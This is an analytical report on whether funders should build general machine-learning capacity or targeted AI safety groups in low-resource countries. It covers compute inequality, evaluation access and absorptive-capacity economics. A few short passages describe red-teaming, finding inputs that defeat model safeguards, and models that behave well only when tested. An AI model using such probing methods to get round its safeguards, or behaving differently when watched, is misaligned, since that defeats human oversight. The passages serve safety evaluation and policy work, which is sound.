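# Broad research capacity or targeted funding: how to build AI safety work in low-resource countries

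## What is being funded, and what safety work requires

AI safety work is research and testing that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Most of it happens in a few wealthy countries, close to the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some funders want more of it done in low-resource countries, which have little research money, specialist staff or compute (computing power) for AI.

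Suppose one such funder has a fixed sum to spend in a single country, say Malawi. The money could endow a master's programme in machine learning at a public university, which would produce graduates every year who could work on whatever they liked. Or it could fund a five-person safety group, which might be testing models within months but would probably close when the grant ran out. The better choice depends partly on what counts as safety work and what that work requires.

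### Kinds of spending

The master's programme receives broad capacity funding, which is money for machine-learning education, research groups and compute that is not tied to safety. Defenders of this approach appeal to absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise, take in and use outside knowledge, which grows out of related knowledge that people already hold. The five-person group depends on targeted funding, which is money for a named organisation or team to do safety research, evaluation or auditing. A funder can give this as core funding (several years of support for the organisation as a whole) or as project funding for one piece of work. The smallest unit of project funding is a fee for testing one model and writing up the result. Safety training programmes, meaning the courses, fellowships and mentoring schemes that move people into the field, fall between the broad and targeted categories.

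In practice, the categories in the middle of this range overlap. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) lists among its authors a coordinator, a former research fellow and an undergraduate researcher from the ILINA Program, an African safety research programme. A grant to ILINA would count as targeted funding, but it would also pay for training. Similarly, broad programmes could support safety work. AI4D (Artificial Intelligence for Development) gives African researchers money and contacts, and a Brookings essay on open-access AI in Africa proposes that such networks also coordinate safety work, for instance by sharing computing resources. Regular paid evaluations can also keep an organisation running much as a core grant does, though less comfortably.

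The labels "broad" and "targeted" are therefore less useful than asking whether the recipient may use the money or training for something other than safety. A graduate of the master's programme may take a job at a bank, but the director of the safety group may not keep the grant if the group becomes a payments company. Fellowships fall in between, because the funder has a say over the fellow's topic for a few months and none afterwards.

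### Research, evaluations and audits

Funding also produces different kinds of output. Safety research yields general knowledge, such as a method for detecting deception in models or an analysis of how a country might regulate them. An evaluation is a narrower, empirical test of what a model or system can do, how it fails and what risks it poses. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual evaluation methods as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), capability benchmarks and risk assessments for a particular domain. An audit is a structured, independent examination of a particular system that is in use or nearly so, such as a lender's credit-scoring tool or a hospital's triage tool, and it produces documented findings about that system.

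The table shows why AI safety work probably involves several different kinds of work, and why competence in machine learning may not be enough for all of them. Its entries are judgements about typical cases, not measurements. GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI models. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that anyone with suitable chips can run and inspect it.

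| Product | Skills | Compute | Model access | Local knowledge | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Machine learning at research level; law or policy for governance work | From a laptop to many GPUs, depending on the question | Open-weight models often suffice | Useful, seldom essential | Little beyond ordinary terms of use |
| Model evaluation | Test design, statistics, software engineering, expertise in the risk at issue | Moderate; low if the developer hosts the model | Queries at the least; internals for high-stakes questions | Essential for local languages and local forms of misuse | Permission to probe the model without losing access |
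| Audit of a system in use | Statistics, law, fieldwork, knowledge of the sector | Usually low | The system as people meet it, plus the operator's records | Essential | A right to records and to publish; a body that acts on findings |

The entries for evaluation draw on a published standard, AEF-1, which Adan and colleagues summarise. It calls for at least open-ended query access, and preferably access to internals; enough compute to repeat tests and explore; enough time; and freedom for evaluators to choose their scope and methods and to present the results as they see fit. Adan and colleagues add test data, tools for running and scoring tests, and the agreements and institutions that keep everything available from year to year.

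A country can contribute some of these inputs without supplying all of them. In 2025 Kenya's AI safety institute (a government-backed body that tests models and studies their risks) took part in an international joint test of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. According to Adan and colleagues, the Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about phishing, impersonation and other fraud, translated test data into Kiswahili and labelled it, and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no published record shows Kenya running the models. Kenya evidently had the skills and local knowledge, but its contribution doesn't show whether it also had the compute and access to repeat the test alone. That depends on whether it had infrastructure authority, meaning control over what the test runs on, as well as design authority, meaning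 the power to decide what to test.

Legal standing is the hardest input for funders to buy. Evaluators who probe a commercial model may lose their accounts or receive legal threats, and Adan and colleagues point to calls for a safe harbour that would protect them. Auditors of a lender's scoring system also need someone who can demand its records, because the system has no public interface. As of December 2024, Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society, which suggests that an audit there would have few official processes to draw on.

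### What an evaluator can see

How much an evaluator can learn about a model depends on how much access the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes four types of access. With black-box access, auditors see only the system's outputs for given inputs. White-box access lets them observe its internal workings without restriction, including the weights and the activations (the numbers the network computes while processing an input). Grey-box access covers only some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes in this category training data, source code, documentation, logs and "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests.

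Access to a model's internals matters because testing its outputs alone can miss dangerous capabilities. A model accepts a practically unlimited range of inputs, so an evaluator who asks ten thousand questions and gets no dangerous answer still doesn't know how it would respond to others. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that sampling cannot cover this range efficiently, so the result depends heavily on the evaluator's skill at drawing out what the model can do. If the model is already on public release, its guardrails may also hide the full extent of its abilities, and query rate limits may keep the sample too small for a statistically significant result. With white-box access, which exposes the internals, an evaluator can use the model's internal signals to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards, or train the model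 a little further to see whether a missing ability was merely dormant.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the case for black-box access. Such access provides concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, lets auditors choose fresh inputs, and still works when the developer changes the architecture. It also suits AI systems unusually well. An auditor who suspects discrimination can easily give a recruitment model the same candidate a thousand times with one detail altered, which would be hard to do with a firm's human recruiters. The paper claims only that black-box access is the necessary minimum, so it does not really contradict Casper and colleagues. Which argument carries more weight depends on what the audit has to show. Queries may be enough to show that a hiring tool marks down women, but they are not enough to show that a model could not help anyone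 make a pathogen, because that claim covers inputs nobody has tried.

For a group in a low-resource country, the obstacles depend on the type of access. Black-box access to a commercial model requires an account and a means of payment. White-box access requires GPUs and the staff to use them if the model is open-weight, and the developer's consent if it is a closed frontier model. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that white-box access to closed frontier models is highly limited for everyone, and that third parties mostly get an interface for queries, rarely more than a few weeks before launch. In the Brookings essay, Sienka Dounia, an African alignment researcher, says that requests for model access meet with scepticism. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with the current limits on access.

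### The starting point

Computing capacity is distributed very unequally between countries. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that in March 2025 the United States hosted around 75% of AI supercomputers by performance and China around 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) uses a wider measure, the capacity of data centres that rent space to outside customers. In June 2025, high-income countries held 77% of this capacity, upper-middle-income countries 18%, lower-middle-income countries 5%, and low-income countries less than 0.1%.

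Pilz and colleagues warn that a machine's location does not settle who can use it, since many are open to customers through the cloud. But in a 2024 count cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. They call countries with chips for training models the Compute North, those with chips for running them the Compute South, and those with neither the Compute Desert. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that compute comes before all other barriers, because large-scale training is impossible without it. That is surely right about training, but evaluation needs far less compute, and an evaluator in Lilongwe can rent a chip in another country. The price of compute will therefore probably limit evaluation before its location does.

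Price is a serious constraint on access to compute. The Brookings essay reports a study of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform, in which 1% had GPUs on their own premises and 4% paid for them in the cloud, where most could afford no more than $1,000 a month. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free cloud tools with usage limits. Adan and colleagues quote a United Nations figure that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate compute, but this appears to be the same 1% and 4% added together, so it is probably not independent confirmation. The Brookings essay also puts the cost of an Nvidia A100, an older chip, at 22% of GDP per head in South Africa and 75% in Kenya. Those percentages seem far too low for the purchase price, but comparing them still shows that the same chip costs more than three times as much relative to income in Kenya as in South Africa.

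Figures on people are less complete. Stanford HAI counts about 110 leading AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants in Switzerland and in Singapore, and about 22 in Italy, the last country in its ranking. For the poorest countries, funders have to rely on cruder measures. The World Bank estimates that fewer than 1% of people in low-income countries have advanced digital skills, compared with 1.6% in lower-middle-income and 3.5% in upper-middle-income countries. Research is spread somewhat more evenly than hardware. Low- and middle-income countries other than China and India produced 23% of the world's AI papers between 2014 and 2023, but under 1% of notable AI models, and attracted under 1% of start-up funding. As a group, they evidently have more research talent than money or hardware to support it, but the group includes countries as different as Brazil and Burundi, so its totals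 are a poor guide to the poorest.

Money for research in general is also short. *Countries Spend Less Than 1% of GDP on Research*, an article from NACOSTI, Kenya's national science commission, cites UNESCO figures for 2018. South Africa spent 0.83% of GDP on research and Egypt 0.72%, while the average in Sub-Saharan Africa was 0.51%. No African country reached 1% that year. The ranking may have shifted since.

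The differences among low-resource countries matter as much as their distance from the leaders. India and Argentina have produced 0.2% and 0.1% of the world's notable AI models, and China is the only other middle-income country the World Bank names as having produced any. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) reports that India is turning from a net exporter of leading AI talent into a net importer, whereas the World Bank puts outflows from Nigeria and Bangladesh at three to four times inflows. The same Stanford chapter counts eight state-backed AI supercomputers in Latin America and the Caribbean in 2025, three in the Middle East and North Africa and two in South Asia, compared with 85 in China and 44 in Europe and Central Asia. Its chart has no line for Sub-Saharan Africa. The chapter's count of AI models also omits the region's smaller language models, such as AfriBERTa and EthioLLM,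 so a gap in its figures can reflect missing data as well as a lack of activity.

"Low-resource country" covers places with very different amounts of technical expertise, and a funder's mistakes will depend on which kind of place they have in mind. India has the expertise, but it is unclear whether any of it will go into safety work. In Malawi, a new safety group might have to recruit from a handful of people whom universities, ministries and telephone companies also want to hire.

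### The dispute over what safety means

A funder also has to decide which dangers the work should address, because people who all call their subject AI safety disagree about this. Orembo (2026) works at the policy institute Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy. Her *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, written in July 2026 after the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive people, help with a biological attack, break into computers or act outside human control. Deployment risks arise when a system interacts with the institutions and people around it. Her examples include a credit score that quietly shuts out informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot refuse, an automated welfare system with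 no appeal, and a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested it in.

Orembo argues that risk depends on both the AI system and its setting, so the same model can pass every frontier safety test and still do harm elsewhere. She also argues that instruments such as transparency reports and risk tiers assume working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity, formal jobs that leave records, and a press that notices failures. Without these conditions, disclosure may have no consequences and the same instruments may do nothing. Orembo concedes that frontier concerns are legitimate and deserve serious attention, but she objects that international testing measures those risks and neglects the ones that arise from the setting. Her evidence is mostly illustrations, the most concrete being a finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that machines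 had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. She gives no count of harms, which would be hard to produce if she is right that nobody is measuring them.

Abungu and colleagues start from much the same institutional weakness, but conclude that countries of the Global South must try to influence frontier AI development now, and that general concern about AI is not enough. They describe six ways in which highly capable AI, meaning systems at or above human level in economically valuable work, could hurt these countries. It could erode the advantage of cheap labour, make armed conflict more destructive, entrench authoritarian governments, manipulate populations that trust technology, further subordinate their cultures, and, if developers fail to align it with human values, cause mass death. They argue that domestic defences would be weak, because citizens would still reach a blocked system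 through virtual private networks, and the data centres running it might lie outside the government's jurisdiction.

The vulnerabilities this reply relies on are well attested, but in December 2024 the effect of highly capable AI on them was still a forecast. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) give a more concrete example in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*. In 2022 a ransomware attack hit more than twenty Costa Rican government agencies and cost, by their account, about 2.4% of a year's GDP. The case shows what a successful cyberattack can do to a small state, whether or not AI was involved, but applying it to AI assumes that better models will make such attacks more frequent or more severe. The reply establishes that frontier risks are not only a concern for rich countries, but a funder with one grant to make also has to compare them with the harms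 on Orembo's list, and the reply does not establish that they outweigh those harms.

Wiaterek and colleagues define AI safety broadly, to include everything from catastrophic misuse to bias and disruption of the labour market. The definition is sensible but doesn't help much in deciding whom to hire. In Orembo's view, the scarce people are those who can demonstrate harm from a system in use, such as a statistician who can work out how a credit score affects market traders without payslips, a lawyer who can obtain the lender's records, or a clinician who speaks the language into which a model is translating dosage instructions. Some knowledge of machine learning helps, but at a level well below a research degree. Orembo would place these experts in a regional institute under the African Union, because she doubts that fifty-four countries could each staff their own.

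On the frontier view, the scarce people for technical evaluation are machine-learning engineers and specialists in cybersecurity or biology. But Abungu and colleagues recommend expert study groups on highly capable AI, national and regional policies that address it, and coalitions of countries that press the leading companies and Western governments. This work requires policy researchers and diplomats with a sound grasp of frontier models, and a master's degree in machine learning is an indirect way to train them.

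The two sides have some common ground on testing models in languages other than English. The Brookings essay says developers test multilingual models mostly in English, and repeats a warning that dangerous capabilities, including disinformation, could go unnoticed in other languages. Either side's priorities would include testing whether a frontier model will write a convincing phishing message in Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language. This test requires engineers who can run the model properly, native speakers who can judge the message, and someone who knows how mobile-money fraud works in Blantyre. The master's programme could supply the engineers some years from now, while the five-person group would have to find them immediately.

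## The case for broad research capacity: the absorptive-capacity argument

The main argument for funding the master's programme ahead of the safety group comes from the economics of innovation. The argument is that a country that does little machine-learning research of its own will also learn little from other people's, including safety research that anyone can download. Economists developed the theory for American manufacturers and later extended it to whole countries, but its application to AI safety is an analogy.

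### Research as a way of learning

Economists traditionally assumed that research produces only new information. On that assumption, a firm has less reason to do research if its findings leak out, because competitors benefit without paying for it. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, assumed that firms also do research to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. Leaks then also give firms a reason to do research, because the more useful knowledge is available from others, the more a firm gains from employing people who can understand it.

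Their equation for the knowledge that a firm gains is:

z = M + γ(θΣMⱼ + T)

Here z is the firm's total gain in usable knowledge, and M is the part that comes from its own research. Mⱼ is the research of one competitor, and ΣMⱼ is the research of all competitors combined. θ is the share of competitors' research that leaks out, from 0 (perfect secrecy) to 1 (no secrets). T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research. The terms in brackets add up to the knowledge available from outside the firm, and γ, the absorptive capacity, is the fraction of it, between 0 and 1, that the firm can take in and apply.

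Suppose that M is 2 and the outside knowledge in the brackets comes to 100. A firm with a γ of 0.02 gains 2 + 0.02 × 100 = 4 units of usable knowledge. If γ rises to 0.10 and nothing else changes, the firm gains 12 units, even though neither it nor anyone else has made more discoveries.

In the theory, γ rises with M because firms build absorptive capacity largely by doing research. One more unit of research is therefore worth 1 + (dγ/dM)(θΣMⱼ + T), where dγ/dM is the amount by which that unit raises γ and θΣMⱼ + T is the outside knowledge available. If the unit raises γ by 0.01, the firm gains one unit of knowledge from discovery, plus one from learning if outside knowledge is 100, or ten if it is 1,000. Nearly all AI knowledge comes from outside a country like Malawi, so most of the value of a Malawian research group would come from what its members could learn from others, and a funder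 who judged the group by its published discoveries would miss it.

*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) attributes the link between doing research and understanding it to the psychology of memory. It cites evidence that people store new facts by connecting them to what they already know, so a subject gets easier to learn as they learn more of it. In one example, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who began with LISP. But people who stop practising one kind of problem before they have mastered it carry little over to the next, which is a reason to doubt that a two-week workshop would raise γ much.

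One well-trained person is not enough for an organisation either. They can follow the outside literature and explain it to colleagues, but the colleagues need some background of their own to use it. When a field changes quickly, it is also hard to predict which colleague will most need a particular finding, so Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing a fairly broad range of staff to outside work.

They also describe a trap they call lockout. A firm that never invested in a fast-moving field cannot judge which developments in it matter, so it sees no reason to start. If it notices an opportunity later, starting has become more expensive because it lacks the knowledge the new work builds on. Its managers may be acting rationally at every stage. Lockout is a reason for funders to invest before a country's own universities and companies ask for the money.

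### The evidence from firms

Cohen and Levinthal tested the theory on 1,719 business units in 318 American firms. They used research spending figures from 1975 to 1977 and a survey in which research managers rated how relevant different sciences were to progress in their line of business. They reasoned that firms find basic science harder to use than applied science, which more often addresses their particular needs. If firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more on it where the relevant outside knowledge is harder to learn.

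The data fitted this prediction. In one of Cohen and Levinthal's estimates, each extra point of relevance that managers gave a basic science on a seven-point scale was associated with research spending that was higher by 0.189 percentage points of sales. For an applied science, spending was lower by 0.080 percentage points. Computer science was an exception, because it is an applied science but its effect was similar to that of some basic sciences. They suggest this may be because the field moves quickly, and keeping up with faster progress takes more staff. If so, AI should be especially hard to learn from outside.

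This evidence is indirect. It measures what firms spent, not what they learned, so it shows only that managers behaved as if research helped their firms learn. It also comes from manufacturers in a rich country with plenty of engineers to hire.

### From firms to countries

*Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (Aghion and Jaravel, 2015) applies the idea to countries. In a model it describes, productivity grows partly through innovation at home and partly through imitation of the world's best technology, and the potential gain from imitation is proportional to the gap between a country's productivity and the leaders'. For a country with a tenth of the leaders' productivity, that gap is nine times its own level, while for a country with nine-tenths it is only a ninth. Poor countries would catch up very quickly if imitation took no effort. But imitation also requires research, and in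 one version of the theory, the further behind a country is, the more skilled workers it needs to catch up. Countries with little absorptive capacity may then fall further behind each time the leaders advance. Private investors may not prevent this, because they do not receive all the benefits of a better-educated country, so there is a role for public or charitable money.

In *South-South AI Collaboration*, Sharma and Munga (2026) describe how Brazil gave several African countries farming techniques it had developed for its own savannah. Some of these techniques degraded the soil and strained water supplies there. Farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia then modified the techniques to use less water. Sharma and Munga conclude that meaningful adaptation often requires domestic capabilities, and they expect gaps in capacity to matter even more for AI because the technology changes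 quickly.

However, the theory does not automatically favour a master's degree. Aghion and Jaravel report a study of American states which found that research education did more for growth in the states closest to the productivity frontier, while two-year colleges did more in the states far below it. They also cite a cross-country study that found a stronger link between university-level education and productivity growth in countries nearer the frontier. These studies measured economic growth, so they are at most indirect evidence about safety work. But they suggest that a funder interested in broad capacity in Malawi should at least compare the master's programme with good undergraduate teaching in programming and statistics.

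### The aid absorption limit

People who work in foreign aid use "absorptive capacity" differently, to mean the point beyond which a country cannot make good use of more money. Leahy and Neary (2007) say that Cohen and Levinthal were apparently the first to apply the existing term to individual firms. The two meanings are easy to confuse, so "aid absorption limit" is a better name for the one used in foreign aid.

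Clemens and Radelet (2003), in a chapter also called *Absorptive Capacity*, ask how much money poor countries could use from the Millennium Challenge Account, a planned American aid fund of up to $5 billion a year. They define the limit as the point where the return on additional aid falls to the lowest level a donor will accept. Returns usually fall because the money creates demand for something scarce, such as doctors, warehouses, competent administrators or senior officials' time. Aid projects can also weaken a government by hiring away its most talented staff. Donors make these problems worse when each has its own procedures, and some countries receive more than a thousand aid missions a year.

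A university department could have plenty of absorptive capacity and still be at its aid absorption limit. Its researchers might easily follow the latest work on language models while its only administrator was too busy to process another grant, in which case the department would need a second administrator. A well-managed charity without any scientists could have the opposite problem. It would spend a large grant on schedule and account for every dollar, but its staff would learn little from the technical literature, so more research training would help.

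Clemens and Radelet collected studies of aid and growth which imply that extra aid stops adding to growth once total aid reaches between 15% and 45% of a country's GDP. They call these figures "broadly indicative at best", and they chose studies that had found a positive effect of aid. Malawi was among the countries they thought needed careful attention. Its aid averaged 22.4% of national income in the late 1990s, and a proportional share of the new fund would have raised this to 33.3%.

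No plausible safety grant would change such percentages. Malawi's aid in those years averaged $435 million a year, and a five-person group might cost a few hundred thousand dollars. But a safety funder could reach a limit in one small labour market where few people can run and debug a large model. Even a modest grant there might mostly raise salaries. Clemens and Radelet point out that well-targeted aid can relieve a shortage, for example by training specialists, although some shortages take longer to relieve. They later found, in *The Millennium Challenge Account* (2005), that the countries which had used aid best needed steady, moderately large commitments lasting decades. Most research grants don't last that long.

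*Aid absorption*, a review on the British government's website, notes that good use of aid also depends on the donor's ability to assess the recipient's constraints. A foundation whose staff cannot tell a capable machine-learning group from one that only sounds capable will make poor grants, whether broad or targeted.

### Returns to research in poor countries

If research brings both discoveries and the ability to learn from others, poor countries should gain a great deal from it. Estimates of the social return to research and development (R&D) in advanced economies are often above 40% a year. A study of OECD members found that returns rise with a country's distance from the technological frontier, and extrapolating that trend to the poorest countries gives returns of hundreds of per cent. Yet according to the World Bank blog post *Why don't poor countries do R&D?*, even middle-income countries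 often spend well under 0.5% of GDP on R&D, compared with 3% or more in advanced countries.

Cirera and Maloney call this combination of high apparent returns and low investment the innovation paradox, which is also the title of their 2017 World Bank book. According to a summary on the economics site VoxEU, they argue that returns in the poorest countries are not really so high, because knowledge is worth little without other things that these countries also lack. A research subsidy achieves little without trained researchers, and a good idea from a university achieves little if no local firm has managers able to use it. An entrepreneur with a good idea may be unable to borrow, import machinery or find qualified workers.

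The main evidence comes from Goni Pacchioni and Maloney (2017), in a paper also called *Why don't poor countries do R&D?*. They used data on many countries, in five-year periods between 1960 and 2010, to estimate how much physical capital, educated labour and research each contributed to output. Most such studies assume that research contributes the same amount everywhere, or at least across a broad group of countries, but they let its contribution vary with a country's income. Because richer countries can afford more research, a simple correlation could reflect the effect of wealth rather than the effect of research. To reduce this problem, they used earlier values of the data and a measure of intellectual property rights as instruments, which are variables meant to influence research spending without affecting output in any other way.

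The contributions of capital and labour were roughly constant across income levels, but the return to research followed an inverted U. It peaked at about the income level of present-day Argentina, declining towards the richest countries and falling sharply towards the poorest, where it may have been negative. On this account, Brazil is fairly close to the peak, India is well below it and Malawi is near the bottom.

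The estimates are averages for an income level, so they cannot establish the return in any particular country. The instruments are also questionable, because a country that protects intellectual property usually has better courts and a more reliable government, which could raise output without any research. The broad pattern is still plausible, because the missing complements are well documented and the explanation does not depend on the exact returns.

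This result supports the claim that a safety grant may achieve little where the surrounding institutions are weak, but it applies equally to broad capacity funding, such as a grant to a machine-learning department. According to the VoxEU summary, the governments with the most problems to fix are the least able to fix them. The summary suggests that very low-income countries might concentrate on firms' basic capabilities and leave large research investments until later. A funder who took this advice literally would not pay for the master's programme in Malawi either.

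The low estimated returns are a better guide to the prospects of local safety audits than to those of frontier model evaluations. The studies measure output, and returns are low in large part because firms cannot turn research into products. A model evaluation needs no local firm to commercialise it, because a developer or regulator abroad could act on the result, though it still needs good researchers, competent managers and reliable electricity. An audit of a Malawian lender depends much more on local conditions, since somebody in Malawi has to be willing and able to act on the findings.

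### The argument applied to safety work

Cohen and Levinthal wrote about manufacturers, and the later economists wrote about growth. Sharma and Munga discuss adopting and adapting AI, not AI safety. The application to safety is therefore reconstructed from their work.

The argument starts with the stock of outside knowledge about AI safety, which includes published methods, free testing software, and open-weight models to test. Nearly all of it comes from outside Malawi, and it keeps growing. How much of it a Malawian group could use would depend on whether its staff could train, probe and debug models themselves.

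Suppose the five-person group asks a model to write a phishing message in Chichewa, and the model produces nonsense. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have refused in a confusing way, the test software may have cut off its answers, or the prompts may have used a format it handles badly. An experienced engineer would check each explanation, and might then train the model briefly on Chichewa text to see whether the ability appeared. A group without such an engineer would probably report that the model was harmless in Chichewa, and that report could do more damage than no test at all.

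If nobody in the country can do AI safety work, a targeted grant will tend to pay for a substitute. The cheapest is a report that summarises other people's findings. Such a report can help a government form a policy, but it adds no new tests.

Another possibility is to bring in staff from abroad. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that companies can simply buy absorptive capacity by hiring people or consultants, because newcomers take a long time to learn an organisation's needs, routines and contacts. Their doubt concerns knowledge that has to fit with a company's other activities, so it applies less to a new safety group, which has no established routines, and hardly at all to a standard test that works the same way everywhere. For the Chichewa test, though, the engineer would have to work closely with people who know the language and the local forms of fraud, and they would need some knowledge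 in common. An engineer who left after six months would take most of that knowledge with them.

The third substitute is the existing supply of local talent. If Malawi had eight people who could do the engineering, and four of them taught at universities, a safety group that hired three of the teachers would look like a success in its grant report. But the country would still have eight engineers, and its students would have one teacher instead of four. Clemens and Radelet describe aid projects doing the same thing to governments by recruiting their best officials. Broad funding is supposed to avoid this by increasing the number of engineers.

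In its first few years, however, the master's programme would have to hire its lecturers from the same eight people. A broad grant can therefore reach the aid absorption limit just as a targeted one can. Its advantage is that the lecturers it funds train others, so the shortage should ease with time if enough of the graduates stay in the country.

A more serious objection is that some knowledge requires very little background. Cohen and Levinthal say that when outsiders can use a piece of knowledge without special expertise, doing their own research doesn't help them absorb it. They expect an innovation to spread faster when it is built into equipment than when its users need their own expertise. Ready-made evaluation software is similar, since a competent programmer with no research training could run a published set of tests on a new model and report the scores. The argument for broad capacity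 applies mainly to designing a new test, adapting an old one to a new language, or explaining a surprising result. Much, but not all, of what a low-resource country could add to existing safety work is of this kind.

Kenya's part in the joint test of AI agents also somewhat weakens the argument, because its contribution was valuable even though there is no evidence that its researchers ran the models. A country without much machine-learning capacity can do useful safety work if partners supply the rest, for as long as those partners want to continue.

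### Current broad programmes

Several large funders already pay for broad AI capacity in Africa. The largest of their programmes is AI for Development, a £58 million partnership between Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and Canada's International Development Research Centre. According to iAfrica, a technology news site, one of its projects is a GPU cluster for AI research at the University of Cape Town, which the university describes as the largest of its kind in Africa.

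The university plans to have the cluster running within a year of the announcement. It aims for about 100 active users in the first year, and 300 users at five or more institutions within three years. These targets look realistic because the university is building on ilifu, a research cloud that already has more than 600 active users. The planned research includes climate models, health forecasts, astronomy and language processing for African languages. The project will also offer training workshops for early-career researchers, and a team of social scientists will study who gets access.

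The cluster would suit safety work well, although safety is not on the list of planned uses. It will support fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and inference (running a finished model). An evaluator with time on it could examine the internals of open-weight models that are too big for an ordinary laptop. But the university allocates that time, and a project on malaria or drought might well have a better claim to it than a safety project.

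Google's AI Research Foundations programme works on the supply of teachers. Whitehead (2026) reported in November, in *Google-Backed AI Research Programme Reaches South African Universities*, that the programme aims to teach advanced AI at African universities with money from Google.org, the company's charitable arm. In South Africa, it is starting with lecturers from five universities. Starting with lecturers makes sense if a shortage of them limits the number of students, because each lecturer can go on to teach many classes.

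African governments have their own programme, the Science Granting Councils Initiative, a group of 20 national research funders in sub-Saharan Africa. In 2026 it invited applications for $12 million in research grants, due by 25 September. ICTworks, a site about technology in development, reports that AI and digital technology is one of five themes. If the themes received equal shares, which the councils have not promised, this one would get about $2.4 million. Each application must come from at least three institutions in three countries, and each institution can ask for between CA$50,000 and CA$300,000 for up to 36 months. Spread over 36 months, the maximum gives an institution CA$100,000 a year, enough for a few researchers but not for a new department.

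The call supports AI tools for fields such as health and farming, the use of AI in science, technical training, and start-ups. None of these is labelled safety research. A group that wanted to test medical chatbots in Hausa could perhaps present its work as part of a health project, but it would compete with groups that wanted to build such chatbots.

Some countries pay for broad capacity themselves. Sharma and Munga report that India's government subsidises access to a pool of about 18,000 GPUs. Researchers and start-ups can get up to 40% off, and start-ups that build foundation models (large general-purpose models) pay nothing, though participating companies must give the state a stake of roughly 2% to 4%. Brazil has a national supercomputer at a public research laboratory, and South Africa's public computing centre also serves researchers in neighbouring countries. Sharma and Munga warn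 that most poorer countries could not copy India, which has a large budget, many engineers and more bargaining power with suppliers. They think such countries could share facilities, as some of South Africa's neighbours do.

None of these programmes has yet produced evidence about safety, and the newest have hardly begun. Capacity programmes in health and agriculture have a longer record. But the existing sums affect what a safety funder can expect from contributing. A grant of £500,000 would add less than 1% to AI for Development's funding. Other donors might also reduce their contributions in response. Clemens and Radelet considered this possibility for the Millennium Challenge Account and found that other donors had historically shown only a weak tendency to withdraw when American aid to a peaceful country rose sharply. The tendency was not statistically significant, so displacement is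 a risk to check for, but not a reason to assume the money would be wasted.

### How closely machine learning is related to safety

The absorptive-capacity argument is weakest where it moves from machine learning in general to safety. According to the theory, people absorb new knowledge when they already have related knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal say that some of this existing knowledge should be very closely related to the new material, and the rest more varied but still related. A defender of broad funding has to show that general training in machine learning is close enough to safety.

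One of their examples suggests that it may not be. Programmers who knew Pascal adopted certain software engineering practices more readily than those who knew Fortran, because Pascal's structure was closer to the principles behind those practices. Similarly, a student who spends two years making crop-disease classifiers more accurate will learn to train models and measure their average performance. A safety evaluator looks for rare failures that the developer did not anticipate, sometimes in a model that has learned to behave well when tested. The student would probably learn to do this faster than someone who had never trained a model, but perhaps more slowly than a graduate of a course that had covered it.

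Some kinds of safety work are also closer to general machine-learning training than others. Examining a model's internals to find out what it can do is applied machine learning, so general training is clearly relevant. Auditing a credit-scoring system requires mostly statistics, law and fieldwork, so training investigators at a data protection authority would build more closely related knowledge than a machine-learning degree would. Anyone who shares Orembo's view that the neglected risks come from systems already in use should find the argument for machine-learning education much less persuasive.

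Lockout is also a problem for defenders of broad funding. If people without any background in a field fail to see what is important in it, a strong machine-learning department with no safety researchers may ignore safety altogether. Its members could understand a new paper on deceptive models but would have no particular reason to read it. Cohen and Levinthal say that a firm wanting knowledge unrelated to its current work must deliberately build the capacity to absorb it, because that capacity will not arise as a by-product of the work. If safety is distant enough from ordinary machine learning, the same theory supports targeted funding.

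Defenders of broad funding can reply with another part of that theory. When nobody knows which outside knowledge will be useful, a varied background is safer than a narrow one, because new knowledge is more likely to connect with something familiar. Cohen and Levinthal use this idea to explain why companies pay for basic research whose results they can't keep to themselves. The research gives their staff the general background to respond quickly when a competitor makes an advance. Methods of testing AI change with the models, so this year's methods may not work on next year's models, and people who understand how models learn could adapt more easily than people trained only in those methods.

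Both considerations are reasonable, and nobody appears to have measured which matters more. A funder could begin to test this fairly simply by giving the same published safety evaluation to recent graduates of a general machine-learning programme and to people from a short safety course, asking both groups to reproduce it and adapt it to a local language, and comparing the time they took and the errors they made. This would measure what people can absorb, but not whether they go on to choose safety work.

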